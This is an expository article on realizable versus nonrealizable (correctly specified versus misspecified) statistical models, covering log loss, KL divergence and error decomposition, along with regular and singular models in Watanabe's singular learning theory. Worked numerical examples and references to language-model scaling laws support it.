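# Realizable and nonrealizable learning: when the true distribution lies inside or outside a parametric model

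## Statistical models, true distributions and how error is measured

A learning problem is realizable when the probability distribution that generated the data belongs to the family of distributions the learner is fitting, and nonrealizable when it does not. A pollster who models every answer as a flip of the same biased coin has a realizable problem if respondents answer independently and with the same probability. An engineer who fits a bell curve to waiting times has a nonrealizable problem, because a bell curve always gives some probability to negative values, and waiting times can't be negative. With enough data, the pollster's estimate can get as close as desired to the true distribution, but the engineer's will approach only the best available bell curve, so some error will always remain.

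Much of the theory of realizable and nonrealizable learning comes from Sumio Watanabe of the Tokyo Institute of Technology, who developed it for models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings can produce the same distribution. The theory mostly uses the tools of ordinary statistics.

### Models, likelihood and belief

Data come from a true distribution q, which the learner (a person or a program) does not know. A sample consists of n independent draws X1, …, Xn from q. Real data often violate this independence. For example, *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) points out that the successive words of a text are not independent draws. The learner uses a parametric model p(x|w), which is a family of probability distributions indexed by a list w of d numbers, called the parameters.

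A very small model will serve as the running example: "normal with unknown mean μ and variance 1". It has one parameter, and its members are bell curves of identical width that differ only in where they sit:

p(x|μ) = (1/√(2π)) exp(−(x − μ)²/2)

The likelihood of w is the product p(X1|w) × … × p(Xn|w), which is the probability (for continuous data, the probability density) that the model with parameter w assigns to the sample. Maximum likelihood chooses the parameter ŵ that makes this product largest. In the normal-mean model, ŵ is the sample average. If the observations are −0.4, 1.2 and 2.2, their average is 1.0, so maximum likelihood selects the normal distribution with mean 1.0 and variance 1.

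A Bayesian learner starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the parameter w. It multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the product so that the total probability is one. This gives the posterior, which concentrates on parameters that fit the sample well. To predict the next observation, the learner averages the model's distributions, weighted by the posterior, to get the predictive distribution. With a very broad prior and the three observations above, the posterior for μ is close to a normal with mean 1.0 and variance 1/3, and the predictive distribution is close to a normal with mean 1.0 and variance 4/3. Every distribution in the model has variance 1, so the predictive distribution lies outside the model.

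The prior need not state what the learner knew beforehand, as Watanabe (2010) remarks in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion*. Watanabe (2022), in *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source*, argues that anyone who writes down a model and a prior of this kind has already accepted that there is a q. Such a person treats the order of the observations as irrelevant, and by de Finetti's theorem an infinite sequence with that property behaves like independent draws from some distribution q, which is itself drawn from an unknown distribution over distributions. The mathematics is the same whether one regards q as a fact about the world or as an abstraction in the modeller's mind.

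### Log loss, entropy and KL divergence

Log loss is a score for comparing predictions. If a learner predicts with the distribution p and the value x occurs, the log loss is −log p(x), measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The loss is 0.69 nats if the learner gave x probability one half and 4.6 nats if it gave x probability one in a hundred, and it grows without bound as the probability approaches zero. The average log loss of p(x|w) over a sample of n values is −1/n times the logarithm of the likelihood, so the maximum likelihood parameter also minimizes the average log loss on the sample.

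What matters for prediction is the average over everything q might produce, the expected loss

L(w) = −∫ q(x) log p(x|w) dx

Some of this loss is unavoidable. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, a forecaster who predicts 70% still loses 0.611 nats per flip on average. This is the coin's entropy. The entropy of a distribution q is S = −∫ q(x) log q(x) dx, with a sum replacing the integral for discrete outcomes such as coin flips. A forecaster who predicts 50% loses 0.693 nats per flip on average. The difference, 0.082 nats, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true distribution to the predicted one, which is the average extra log loss from predicting with one distribution when another is true.

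The same accounting works for any model, and takes one line. Add and subtract log q(x) inside the integral:

L(w) = −∫ q(x) log q(x) dx + ∫ q(x) log(q(x)/p(x|w)) dx = S + KL(q‖p(·|w))

The KL divergence is never negative. It is minus the average of log(p/q) under q, and since log t is at most t − 1 for every positive t, that average is at most the average of p/q − 1, which is at most zero. The KL divergence equals zero only when the two distributions coincide. So L(w) is at least S, and it equals S exactly when p(x|w) = q(x) (Watanabe, 2012, *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*). Because the entropy S does not depend on the model or the prior (Watanabe, 2022, *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*), lowering the expected log loss is the same as moving closer to q in KL divergence.

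Swapping the two distributions can change the KL divergence, so it is not a distance in the usual sense. Here the average is always over the true distribution. For continuous data, the entropy depends on the unit of measurement and can be negative. Recording lengths in millimetres instead of metres adds log 1000, about 6.9 nats, to the entropy and to every model's loss. The KL divergence stays the same, which is why differences in loss are more informative than the losses themselves.

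### Where a learner's loss comes from

Let w0 be an optimal parameter, one that minimizes the expected loss L(w), and let L0 = L(w0) be the best loss the model can attain. A learner who has settled on some ŵ after seeing a sample then has an expected loss in three parts:

L(ŵ) = S + (L0 − S) + (L(ŵ) − L0)

The entropy S comes from the randomness of the data. The approximation error L0 − S is the KL divergence from q to the best distribution in the model, and it is zero exactly when that distribution equals q, which is the realizable case. The estimation error L(ŵ) − L0 arises because ŵ is found from a finite sample. More data reduces the estimation error, which under ordinary conditions shrinks to zero as the sample grows. Only a different model can reduce the approximation error, and only a change in the task can reduce the entropy, such as predicting y from a more informative input x.

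In the normal-mean model every part has a simple form. If the truth has mean m and variance v, whatever its shape, then

L(μ) = ½ log(2π) + (v + (m − μ)²)/2

and the best choice is μ = m. Let the truth be normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Then μ = 0 reproduces it and the approximation error is 0. Now let the true variance be 4. The best parameter is still μ = 0, but every curve in the model is too narrow. *Diffusion Models* (2025), a mathematical introduction to that class of models, derives the general formula for the KL divergence between two normal distributions; with equal means and variances 4 and 1 it gives (4 − 1 − log 4)/2, about 0.807 nats. That is the approximation error with ten observations and with ten billion. (With truth and prediction reversed, the figure would be only 0.318: under log loss, predicting too narrowly costs more here than predicting too widely.)

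The learner with the three observations chose μ = 1.0. The true mean is 0, so this choice adds (1.0 − 0)²/2 = 0.5 nats of estimation error in either world.

| Nats per observation | True variance 1 | True variance 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of q | 1.419 | 2.112 |
| Approximation error | 0 | 0.807 |
| Estimation error when the fitted mean is 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Expected loss of the fitted curve | 1.919 | 3.419 |

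As the sample grows, the fitted mean approaches 0 and the value in the third row shrinks to 0, at a rate that depends on the true variance.

For a Bayesian learner, the expected loss of the predictive distribution replaces L(ŵ), and the estimation error can then be negative. This cannot happen when ŵ is a parameter of the model, because nothing in the model has a lower expected loss than w0. Had the three observations averaged 0.5, the predictive distribution would have been close to a normal with mean 0.5 and variance 4/3. Against a truth with variance 4, its expected loss would have been 2.66 nats, compared with 2.92 for the best single curve in the model. Averaging the narrow curves produces a wider one, which in this case is closer to the true variance. The advantage does not last, since the posterior tightens with more data and the predictive variance falls back towards 1.

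The three-part split is standard, but its terminology varies. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, add an optimization error, the amount by which a training algorithm falls short of the best fit to the sample, which many analyses assume is zero. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* uses "approximation gap" for how far a trained network's loss on its own training data exceeds the irreducible error, which is a different quantity from L0 − S. The better-known split into bias and variance is related, but it compares the learner's average prediction, over many possible samples, with the truth. Neal (2019), in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, notes that its terms sum to the expected loss for squared error but not for log loss, whereas the split into approximation and estimation error holds for any loss because it only involves subtraction.

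Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, applied the same accounting to language models, which predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. From several hundred training runs they fitted the formula

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The constant stands for the entropy of text, the second term for the approximation error of a network of limited size, and the third for the limits of the data, together with whatever the optimizer leaves undone in a single pass through them. Put in the figures for Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that they trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and the formula attributes about 0.08 nats per token to size and 0.16 to data. On this picture language modelling is nonrealizable at every finite size. *Training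 Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), which fits a formula of the same kind, is blunt about it: even unlimited data would not let a finite network capture the true distribution perfectly.

### Training loss and generalization loss

A learner cannot compute the expected loss L(w) because it depends on the unknown distribution q. The learner can compute the training loss L̂(w), the average of −log p(Xi|w) over the sample. The generalization loss is the expected log loss on a fresh draw from q, which for a fitted parameter ŵ is L(ŵ). For any parameter w fixed in advance, the training loss is an unbiased estimate, meaning that its average over all possible samples equals L(w). But the learner chooses ŵ using the sample, which makes the loss on that sample a biased estimate of the true loss, a general point made in *Bound to Disagree* (2026).

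For maximum likelihood, the direction of the bias follows from two inequalities that hold whether or not q belongs to the model. First, ŵ minimizes the loss on the sample, so L̂(ŵ) ≤ L̂(w0), and the average of L̂(w0) over samples is L0. Second, w0 minimizes the expected loss on fresh data, so L0 ≤ L(ŵ). On average, then, the training loss is at most L0 and the generalization loss is at least L0.

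On the three observations, the fitted mean of 1.0 has a training loss of 1.492 nats, 0.5 nats lower than the 1.992 of the true mean, 0. This is because the mean was fitted to chance variation in that sample. On fresh data, the fitted mean's loss is 0.5 nats higher than the true mean's, which is the estimation error in the table.

This holds on average, but in a particular sample the training loss may exceed the generalization loss, for example if the draws include several extreme values. Chance variation moves L̂(w0) away from L0 by an amount of order 1/√n, while the average optimism is typically of order 1/n, so in a large sample the chance variation is often larger. For the Bayesian versions of both losses, Watanabe (2018), in *Equations of States in Statistical Learning for a Nonparametrizable and Regular Case*, proves that the average gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n when the true distribution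 lies outside the model and the best parameter is unique and sharply determined. Watanabe's earlier results gave the same rate for true distributions inside the model.

A gap between training and generalization loss is therefore not evidence that the model is wrong. Neal illustrates the difference with noisy points along a sine wave. A straight line fits both the sample and new points badly, because no straight line resembles a sine wave. A very flexible curve passes through every point in the sample, fitting the noise as well, so it fits new points badly.

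Scoring the fit on observations kept out of training removes the optimism, but dividing the loss into entropy and approximation error would still require knowing q. Someone who tests the curve with mean 0 on unlimited new data from the normal with variance 4 will measure 2.919 nats, but cannot tell from that number that 0.807 nats were avoidable. This is a practical problem for text, because the entropy term in a formula like Hoffmann and colleagues' comes from extrapolating a fitted curve. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates from the losses of publicly released models to a floor of 0.593 bits per byte (a bit is 0.69 nats), under its own test settings. The best model it measured, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Base, reached 0.638. The true floor cannot be higher than the average loss a model has achieved over the whole distribution, but it could be anywhere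 below that, so the paper repeats its calculations with different assumed floors between 0.593 and 0.638.

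## What it means for the truth to lie inside or outside a model

### The condition and its names

A true distribution q is realizable by a model p(x|w) if some parameter w0 gives p(x|w0) = q(x), except at values of x that have total probability zero. The learner need not know w0 or be able to find it. If no such parameter exists, q is nonrealizable. Realizability does not determine how many parameters give the best fit or how sharply the expected loss rises around them.

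In the *Equations of States* paper, Watanabe calls the same two conditions parametrizable and nonparametrizable. (A nonparametric model, by contrast, is one without a fixed, finite list of parameters.) In *Asymptotic learning curve and renormalizable condition in statistical learning theory*, Watanabe (2010) defines "realizable" using the parameters that minimize the expected loss L(w). Watanabe assumes that at least one such parameter exists and that all of them give the same distribution, p0. Then q is realizable if q = p0.

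The two definitions agree whenever those assumptions hold. If a member of the model equals q, it alone attains the lowest possible loss, the entropy S, so it must be p0. Two different distributions can therefore tie for best only when the truth lies outside the model. Suppose a model contains only two normal distributions, with means −1 and 1, and the truth is a normal distribution with mean 0, all with variance 1. Both members are 0.5 nats from the truth, so there is no single p0. In the 2012 paper on the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion, Watanabe also requires an optimal parameter to lie in the interior of the parameter set.

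Statisticians usually describe Watanabe's condition in terms of specification. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, calls a model correctly specified if some parameter gives the distribution of the data, and misspecified otherwise.

A third vocabulary, from José Bernardo and Adrian Smith's textbook *Bayesian Theory* (1994), matches the other two less closely. They consider an analyst with a list of models to compare. Gutiérrez-Peña (2022) restates their three views in *Model selection as point estimation*. On the M-closed view, the analyst believes that one of the listed models is true. On the M-completed view, the analyst has a separate belief model for the data, usually a more complicated one, and judges the listed models against it. On the M-open view, the listed models are again simply the ones available, but the analyst has no overall belief model to judge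 them by, perhaps for lack of time or competence.

These are attitudes of the analyst, who may be mistaken, but later authors often treat them as facts about the world. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, use M-complete to mean that a true model exists outside the list, and M-open to mean that the analyst knows this but cannot write the true model down. *Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) uses the same wording. *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection* (2015) is closer to the original. In its M-completed view, the analyst abandons the idea of a true model but keeps a reference model. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) drops the middle category and uses M-open for every truth outside the list.

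If M-closed is read as a claim about the world, it means that q is realizable by the union of the listed models. The distinction between M-complete and M-open depends on what the analyst has been able to formulate, so it does not correspond to any property of q or p(x|w).

| Truth inside | Truth outside | Where the terms are common |
|---|---|---|
| realizable, parametrizable | nonrealizable, unrealizable, nonparametrizable | singular learning theory |
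| correctly specified, well specified | misspecified | statistics and econometrics |
| M-closed | M-complete or M-completed, M-open | Bayesian model comparison |

Theorists of classification also use "realizable", but for a condition on decision rules.

### The same source, inside and outside

Realizability is a relation between the true distribution and the model, and both depend on which variables the learner records. Suppose the logarithm of income in some population follows a normal distribution. Fitting normal distributions to log income is then a realizable problem, but fitting them to income itself is not, because incomes in that population are skewed and never negative.

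A truth that lies outside a model can move inside it when the learner records less about each observation. The normal-mean model, whose curves all have variance 1, was 0.807 nats away from a normal truth with mean 0 and variance 4. If the learner records only whether each observation is positive, the approximation error is zero, because the truth and the model at μ = 0 both give a positive observation probability one half. Recording less can't move a truth from inside the model to outside it, so long as the learner takes predictions for the coarser variable from the same model, because a distribution that matches the truth in full detail also matches it in every summary.

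A true distribution that lies inside a model can fall outside it when each observation records more. In a hypothetical town, it rains on half of all days, and each day has an 80% chance of repeating the previous day's weather. A coin with probability one half exactly describes a single day picked at random. For a pair of consecutive days, the true probabilities are 0.4 for two wet days, 0.4 for two dry days and 0.1 for each mixed order. Two independent tosses of the same coin give each of these four outcomes probability 0.25. The divergence is 0.193 nats per pair, and no other coin gives a smaller one.

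Leaving out an input has a similar effect when the learner keeps the same kind of model. A straight-line regression with normal noise may describe y exactly in terms of x and a two-valued variable z. Without z, the scatter of y around the line in x is a mixture of two normal distributions, so the regression with normal noise is wrong. Whether to blame the model or the data for this kind of mismatch is a matter of taste. Jewson does not choose between them, and gives the example of outliers, which people usually treat as a fault in the data but which could equally come from a component that the model lacks.

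### When the curve is right and the noise is wrong

A regression model specifies both the curve that y follows on average and the distribution of the noise around it. If the model contains the true curve but not the true noise distribution, the truth is nonrealizable, because the definition concerns the whole distribution of y given x. The learner may still recover the curve.

Suppose the true relation is a straight line with Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than normal noise, and the learner fits a straight line with normal noise of unknown variance. With unlimited data the learner finds exactly the right line, so the approximation error of 0.072 nats comes entirely from the shape of the noise. Similarly, the normal-mean model had the right mean but the wrong spread when the true variance was 4.

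Whether the learner still recovers the true line depends on which wrong noise law it assumes. Fitting by log loss with normal noise is equivalent to least squares, which estimates the mean, while fitting with Laplace noise estimates the median. These can differ when the noise is skewed. For example, subtracting 1 from an exponential variable with mean 1 gives noise with mean zero and median −0.307. If the true noise has this distribution, a learner that assumes Laplace noise will settle on a line 0.307 units below the true mean, however much data it gets, even though the true line was among the candidates.

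Someone who cares only about the curve can make a weaker claim. Jewson mentions one such approach, a quasi-likelihood that specifies only how the mean and variance of y behave. The straight line with Laplace noise satisfies a claim of this kind. Such a claim is less likely to be false, but it gives the learner no complete predictive distribution for y, and therefore no log loss to compare with other people's.

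### Truths that a model only approaches

The t distributions are bell-shaped curves with heavier tails than the normal. A positive number ν, the degrees of freedom, controls how heavy the tails are, and the curve approaches a normal distribution as ν grows. If the model consists of all t distributions with finite ν and the truth is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the divergence is about 0.00016 nats at ν = 100 and close to 1.75/ν² for large ν. Increasing ν brings the divergence as close to zero as desired, but it never equals zero because no distribution in the model is exactly normal.

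This truth is nonrealizable under the plain definition. The definition that uses p0 doesn't apply, because no parameter minimizes the loss. If L0 is taken to be the infimum of the loss, the approximation error is zero even though the truth lies outside the model. "Zero approximation error" and "realizable" are therefore equivalent only when some parameter minimizes the loss.

Watanabe's theory excludes this case by requiring a closed and bounded parameter set. The learner can meet that requirement in two ways. One is to cap ν at 1000, which gives the model a best member, about 0.0000017 nats from the truth, and makes the problem an ordinary nonrealizable one. The other is to use 1/ν as the parameter and let it run from 0 to 1, where 0 stands for the normal distribution. The truth is then inside the model, but its parameter is at the edge of the parameter set, where the 2012 paper's interior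 condition fails.

The limit case matters in practice because flexible models fall into it. A regression tree divides the inputs into regions and predicts a constant average in each, so no finite tree can equal a sloping line. Basak, Roy and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Dirichlet Process Mixtures of Trees with Gaussian Process Splits*, show why trees can still approximate any continuous curve on a closed, bounded region arbitrarily closely. For any δ > 0, the region can be divided into pieces small enough that the curve varies by less than δ within each, and the tree can predict the curve's value at some point of each piece. With normal noise of variance σ², the divergence is then below δ²/(2σ²). For the line y = x between 0 and 1 with noise variance 1, the divergence is about 0.0004 nats with ten equal pieces and 0.000004 with a hundred.

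Basak and colleagues call their model misspecified, which is literally true, but the word suggests a permanent loss that does not occur here. Jewson's warning that more data generally cannot cure misspecification applies to models with a fixed, finite number of parameters. A learner who grows larger trees as the data accumulate can push the approximation error below any positive level, but then has more quantities to estimate. Similarly, in the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to language models, the term for network size can be made as small as desired by enlarging the network. The proof by Basak and colleagues also requires normal noise with a variance that the model allows, so only the curve may lie outside the model.

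### Infinite divergence

If the truth gives positive probability to outcomes that a model distribution rules out, the KL divergence from the truth to that distribution is infinite. A learner who models delivery times as uniform between 0 and some maximum of at most ten days has infinite expected log loss if one parcel in a thousand takes eleven days. Every parameter is then equally bad, so the learner has no closest distribution to converge to.

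The opposite mistake, giving probability to values that never occur, is much less serious. If the engineer's waiting times are exponential with mean 1, the best normal distribution is only 0.419 nats from the true one, even though it gives probability to negative times.

The divergence can be infinite even when no outcome is impossible under the model. A Cauchy distribution has such heavy tails that its variance is infinite. The log loss of a normal prediction grows with the square of the error, so every normal distribution has infinite expected loss on Cauchy data. Watanabe's 2012 conditions exclude such truths by requiring, among other things, that the log ratio of the best density to any other density in the model have a finite sixth moment under q. Basak and colleagues tested their trees on simulated data with Cauchy noise and report that the intervals had 92% coverage, compared with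 94% under normal noise. Their theorem doesn't explain the Cauchy result, because every tree in the model has normal noise of bounded variance, which makes its divergence from a Cauchy truth infinite.

A model with infinite divergence can still be good for some purposes. The delivery model could be right about 999 parcels in a thousand, but the log loss makes the remaining one decisive. Jewson surveys alternatives that are less sensitive to rare events, such as the total variation distance (the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event). When the truth is inside the model, minimizing a proper measure of this kind gives the same distribution as minimizing the KL divergence, though it often uses the data somewhat less efficiently. The choice of measure doesn't affect whether q is realizable, but when q is outside the model, different measures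 generally give different parameters for the best substitute.

### Averages of model distributions

The convex hull of a model is the set of all weighted averages of its members. A true distribution can lie in the hull but outside the model. For example, the wide normal truth, with mean 0 and variance 4, is not in the normal-mean model, but it is the average of that model's curves when μ is weighted by a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 3.

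A Bayesian predictive distribution is also a weighted average of members, so it may seem that Bayesian learning would find the right mixture. It doesn't, and the reason is visible in the likelihood. With members p1, …, pK and weights π1, …, πK, a Bayesian learner gives the whole sample the probability

Σk πk [pk(X1) × … × pk(Xn)]

whereas a truth in the hull gives it

[Σk πk pk(X1)] × … × [Σk πk pk(Xn)]

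In the Bayesian formula, a single member produces the entire sample and the weights express uncertainty about which one, whereas in the formula for the hull each observation may come from a different member. Because the Bayesian formula uses a single member, its weights concentrate on the one that fits best as data accumulate. Yao and colleagues note that when the truth is outside the list of models, Bayesian model averaging ends up selecting the single model closest to it in KL divergence. The tree mixture of Basak and colleagues also assigns the whole data set to one tree, and they find that the mixture's divergence from the truth per observation tends to that of its best single tree.

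This qualifies a more optimistic remark by the statistician Edward George, reported in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics*, that Bayesian model averaging can improve predictions even when the entire class is misspecified. Averaging can help when there is little data, as in the earlier example of three observations averaging 0.5, but only until the posterior concentrates on one member of the class.

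Learners who want to cover the hull, the set of weighted averages of the listed distributions, must include it in the model. Gutiérrez-Peña does this by treating the weights as parameters and choosing those that maximize the likelihood of the averaged distribution. Any truth in the hull is then realizable. Stacking, the method of Yao and colleagues, also chooses weights by how well the combination predicts.

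### Whether data can settle the question

A goodness-of-fit test compares a sample with what the model would typically produce. It rejects the model if a mismatch that large would occur by chance in fewer than, say, 5% of samples from the model. Sometimes a single observation is enough to refute a model, as a parcel that takes eleven days would refute the delivery model. Passing the test supports a model much less strongly than failing it counts against the model.

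Suppose the model is the standard normal distribution and the true distribution is the t distribution with 100 degrees of freedom. By Pinsker's inequality, any test's probability of rejecting the model can differ between the two distributions by at most √(nK/2), where n is the number of observations and K is the KL divergence for a single observation. Here K = 0.00016, so with 100 observations the limit is 0.09, and a test with a 5% false alarm rate detects the difference at most 14% of the time. With 10,000 observations the limit is about 0.9, so a good test may detect the difference, but no test could reliably detect a t distribution with a million degrees of freedom. For every sample size, some distributions outside the model are too close to it for any test to reliably distinguish them from it.

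The problem is worse when the truth lies outside the model but is a limit of distributions in it. Suppose the model contains every t distribution with finite degrees of freedom ν, and the truth is normal. For any fixed sample size, samples from a t distribution with large enough ν are practically indistinguishable from normal ones. So a test that wrongly rejects the t family at most 5% of the time also rejects it at most 5% of the time when the truth is normal, at every sample size.

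Some large errors are just as hard to detect. Suppose a model treats all 128-bit strings as equally likely, but the true distribution is uniform over only half of them, chosen in an arbitrary pattern. The divergence is log 2, or 0.693 nats. A sample of a million strings will almost certainly contain no repeats, so a tester who doesn't know the pattern has nothing to look for. Averaged over all possible patterns, a test with a 5% false alarm rate detects the difference about 5% of the time. So when the outcome space is large enough, passing a test doesn't show that the model is even close to the truth, unless we assume that the truth has no such hidden structure.

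### "All models are wrong"

Many statisticians think the truth usually lies outside the model. Jewson quotes George Box, "All models are wrong", and agrees that the assumptions behind Bayesian updating almost never hold in practice. Analysts increasingly work with high-dimensional or observational data, for which a correct model is hard to write, and even a very complex model may be misspecified. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* regards the M-open setting as the more realistic one for economics. Smith, Berger and Rosner (2015), in *Pragmatic Bayes*, argue that every digital simulation behaves significantly differently from the system it represents, so analysts should not assume a perfect model. They add that a simulation may still be useful if it can follow the observed behaviour in some way. *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* (2023) raises the possibility that some problems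 have no true model at all, in which case the distinction between inside and outside would not apply.

This seems right as a default for scientific data, but it is false as a universal claim because people can arrange for a model to be true. In a simulation, the programmer picks the distribution and can give the learner a family that contains it (up to the imperfections of the random number generator). Experimenters do the same with people. *Weighting Models* describes an experiment, based on the classic task of guessing which urn a ball came from, in which participants see two models, one of which the experimenters have selected at random to produce the signal. The experimenters supply the models because, with naturally occurring data, nobody knows which models people are considering.

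Even in such a setting, the true model may not predict best. *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* notes that when the true model is complex, a simpler version of it may predict better until the sample is large, because the complex model has more to estimate.

The truth also lies inside the model whenever there are few enough outcomes for the learner to give each its own free probability. Five numbers describe every possible six-sided die, since the sixth probability follows from the others, and one number describes every possible coin, so no distribution of a single roll or toss lies outside such a model. This method soon becomes impractical because the number of outcomes grows so quickly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 sequences of ten. The method also still assumes that the draws are independent. The pollster's coin covers every possible distribution of one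 yes-or-no answer, but respondents who live together may influence each other. A model that allowed for every pattern of dependence among 1,000 respondents would need 2^1000 − 1 parameters, and the pollster would have only one draw to estimate them from.

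## Regular and singular cases, and how they relate to redundancy and simplicity

Realizability concerns how close a model can come to the true distribution, which is a separate question from how precisely data can identify the best parameter. One parameter may fit clearly better than its neighbours, or all the parameters along a line may fit equally well.

### A unique and sharp optimum

A true distribution q is regular for a model if exactly one parameter w0 minimizes the expected loss L(w), and the matrix J of second derivatives of L at w0 is positive definite. If either condition fails, q is singular for the model. For a small step u away from w0,

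L(w0 + u) ≈ L0 + ½ uᵀJu

and "positive definite" means that uᵀJu is above zero for every u other than zero. The loss then rises quadratically in every direction.

In the normal-mean model, L(μ) is a constant plus (m − μ)²/2, where m is the true mean. Its second derivative J is therefore 1, and every true distribution with finite variance is regular, including those outside the model. An error of 0.1 in the mean raises L by 0.005 nats.

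Takio and Suzuki (2025), in *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss*, include the interior condition from Watanabe's 2012 paper in their definition of regularity. At the boundary of the parameter set, the loss may still be decreasing toward the outside, and J alone would then not describe it correctly.

### Identifiability and Fisher information

Two older ideas from statistics describe the model alone, without reference to a truth. A model is identifiable if different parameters always give different distributions. The Fisher information matrix measures how quickly the distribution changes as the parameter moves:

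F(w) = ∫ p(x|w) ∇log p(x|w) ∇log p(x|w)ᵀ dx

A small step u from w changes the distribution by about ½ uᵀF(w)u nats of KL divergence. If that quantity is zero for some direction u, *Notes on Transversality and Statistical Degeneracies in Distributional Models* (2026) describes the model as locally flat there.

When the truth is realizable, J equals the Fisher matrix at w0. To see why, differentiate −log p twice, which gives ∇log p ∇log pᵀ − ∇²p/p. Averaging over q at w0 gives an identity that Watanabe uses in the *Equations of States* paper:

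J = I − Q, where Q = ∫ q(x) ∇²p(x|w0)/p(x|w0) dx

Here I is the average over q of ∇log p ∇log pᵀ. If q(x) = p(x|w0), the two densities in Q cancel, leaving the second derivative of ∫ p(x|w) dx. That integral is 1 for every w, so Q = 0. The average in I is now over the model's own distribution, so I is the Fisher matrix and J = I = F(w0).

When the true distribution lies outside the model, I, J and F can differ. In the normal-mean model with true variance v, J and F are both 1 but I = v, so I is four times J when the true variance is 4.

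Consistent estimation is impossible in a given direction only if moving the parameter that way leaves the distribution unchanged. *Notes on Transversality* concludes that a zero in the Fisher matrix is enough, which is too strong. *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models* (2026) discusses an equal mixture of two normal distributions with variance 1 and means μ and −μ. Swapping the sign of μ doesn't change the mixture, so only |μ| has a meaning. If the truth is a single normal distribution with mean 0, the one optimal parameter is μ = 0, and the divergence near it is about μ⁴/4. The Fisher information at 0 is zero because μ⁴ has no quadratic part. The distribution still changes as μ moves away from 0, though very slowly at first, so a large enough sample will push the estimate towards 0.

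### Singular models and singular truths

In the 2012 paper, Watanabe uses "singular" in two ways. He calls a model regular if it is identifiable and its Fisher matrix is positive definite at every parameter, and singular otherwise. He separately defines when a true distribution is regular or singular for a model, and neither classification determines the other.

Write N(m, v) for the normal distribution with mean m and variance v, and consider the mixture

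p(x|a, b) = (1 − a) N(0, 1) + a N(b, 1)

A two-group mixture model describes a population with one group centred at 0 and another with share a, between 0 and 1, and centre b. The model is singular because every value of b gives the same distribution when a = 0. But a true distribution with a = 0.5 and b = 3 is regular for this model, since no other pair of values produces that distribution and J is positive definite there.

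The difference appears in simulations. In *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, Drton and Plummer (2013) used a version with both centres free, which has three parameters. They measured how much the probability that the model and prior assign to the data falls, relative to the true distribution's likelihood, as the sample grows from 50 to 100 observations. When the data came from two groups centred at −2 and 2, the decline closely matched the standard formula for three parameters. When the data came from N(0, 1), the decline was only about half as large.

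The true distribution can also be singular for a regular model. In the 2010 paper on learning curves, Watanabe takes two-dimensional normal distributions with variance 1 in each coordinate and mean (a, √(a⁴ − a² + 1)). Different values of a give different means, and the Fisher information is at least 1 everywhere. If the true mean is (0, 0), its squared distance from the model's mean is a⁴ + 1, so the divergence is (a⁴ + 1)/2. This is smallest at a = 0, where its second derivative is zero.

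This happens because, near a = 0, the curve runs almost exactly along a circle around the true mean. Moving a from 0 to 0.1 gives a distribution 0.005 nats away from the best one but raises the expected loss by only 0.00005 nats. The Fisher matrix measures the separation between the two distributions, and J determines the increase in loss.

Two small models are enough to produce all four combinations of realizability and regularity:

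| | Regular | Singular |
|---|---|---|
| Realizable | Normal-mean model, truth N(0, 1) | Mixture, truth N(0, 1) |
| Nonrealizable | Normal-mean model, truth N(0, 4) | Mixture, truth N(0, ½) |

In the last cell, the true distribution N(0, ½) lies outside the mixture model, because mixing curves of variance 1 can never give a variance below 1. Under this truth, the ratio of a mixture's density to that of N(0, 1) averages 1 + a(exp(−b²/4) − 1), which is below 1 unless a or b is zero. The average of its logarithm is then below zero, so adding a distinct second group always increases the loss. The closest distribution in the model is therefore N(0, 1), at a distance of 0.097 nats from the truth, and every parameter with a = 0 or b = 0 attains it.

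### Redundant and too simple models

In the *Equations of States* paper, Watanabe connects the two distinctions while discussing layered neural networks and normal mixtures. He writes that the true distribution is realizable and singular if the model is redundant compared with it, and nonrealizable and regular if the model is too simple to approximate it.

The mixture shows how redundancy has this effect. Suppose the true distribution is N(0, 1), so the second group is redundant. Setting its share a to zero removes it, and then its centre b has no effect. Setting b to zero instead places the second group on top of the first, and then a has no effect. As *Illustrating Watanabe’s Singular Learning Theory with a Gaussian Mixture Model* shows, the optimal parameters form two lines that cross at a = b = 0.

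The shape of the loss around the crossing takes a few steps to find. Dividing the mixture by the true density gives 1 + a r(x), with r(x) = exp(bx − b²/2) − 1. Under N(0, 1), r has average zero and its square has average exp(b²) − 1. Since −log(1 + z) is about −z + z²/2 for small z, the divergence close to the crossing is

K(a, b) ≈ a²(exp(b²) − 1)/2 ≈ a²b²/2

Away from the crossing, the loss is flat along each line and curves upwards across it. At the crossing every second derivative is zero, but the parameters still affect the loss, which rises as t⁴/2 along the diagonal a = b = t. Counting the flat directions of J therefore doesn't describe the loss at such a point. *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*, an online introduction to singular learning theory, warns against inferring from zero second derivatives that the parameters have no effect. The line a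 = 0 is at the edge of the parameter set, but most of the line b = 0 is in the interior, so the singularity is not merely an edge effect.

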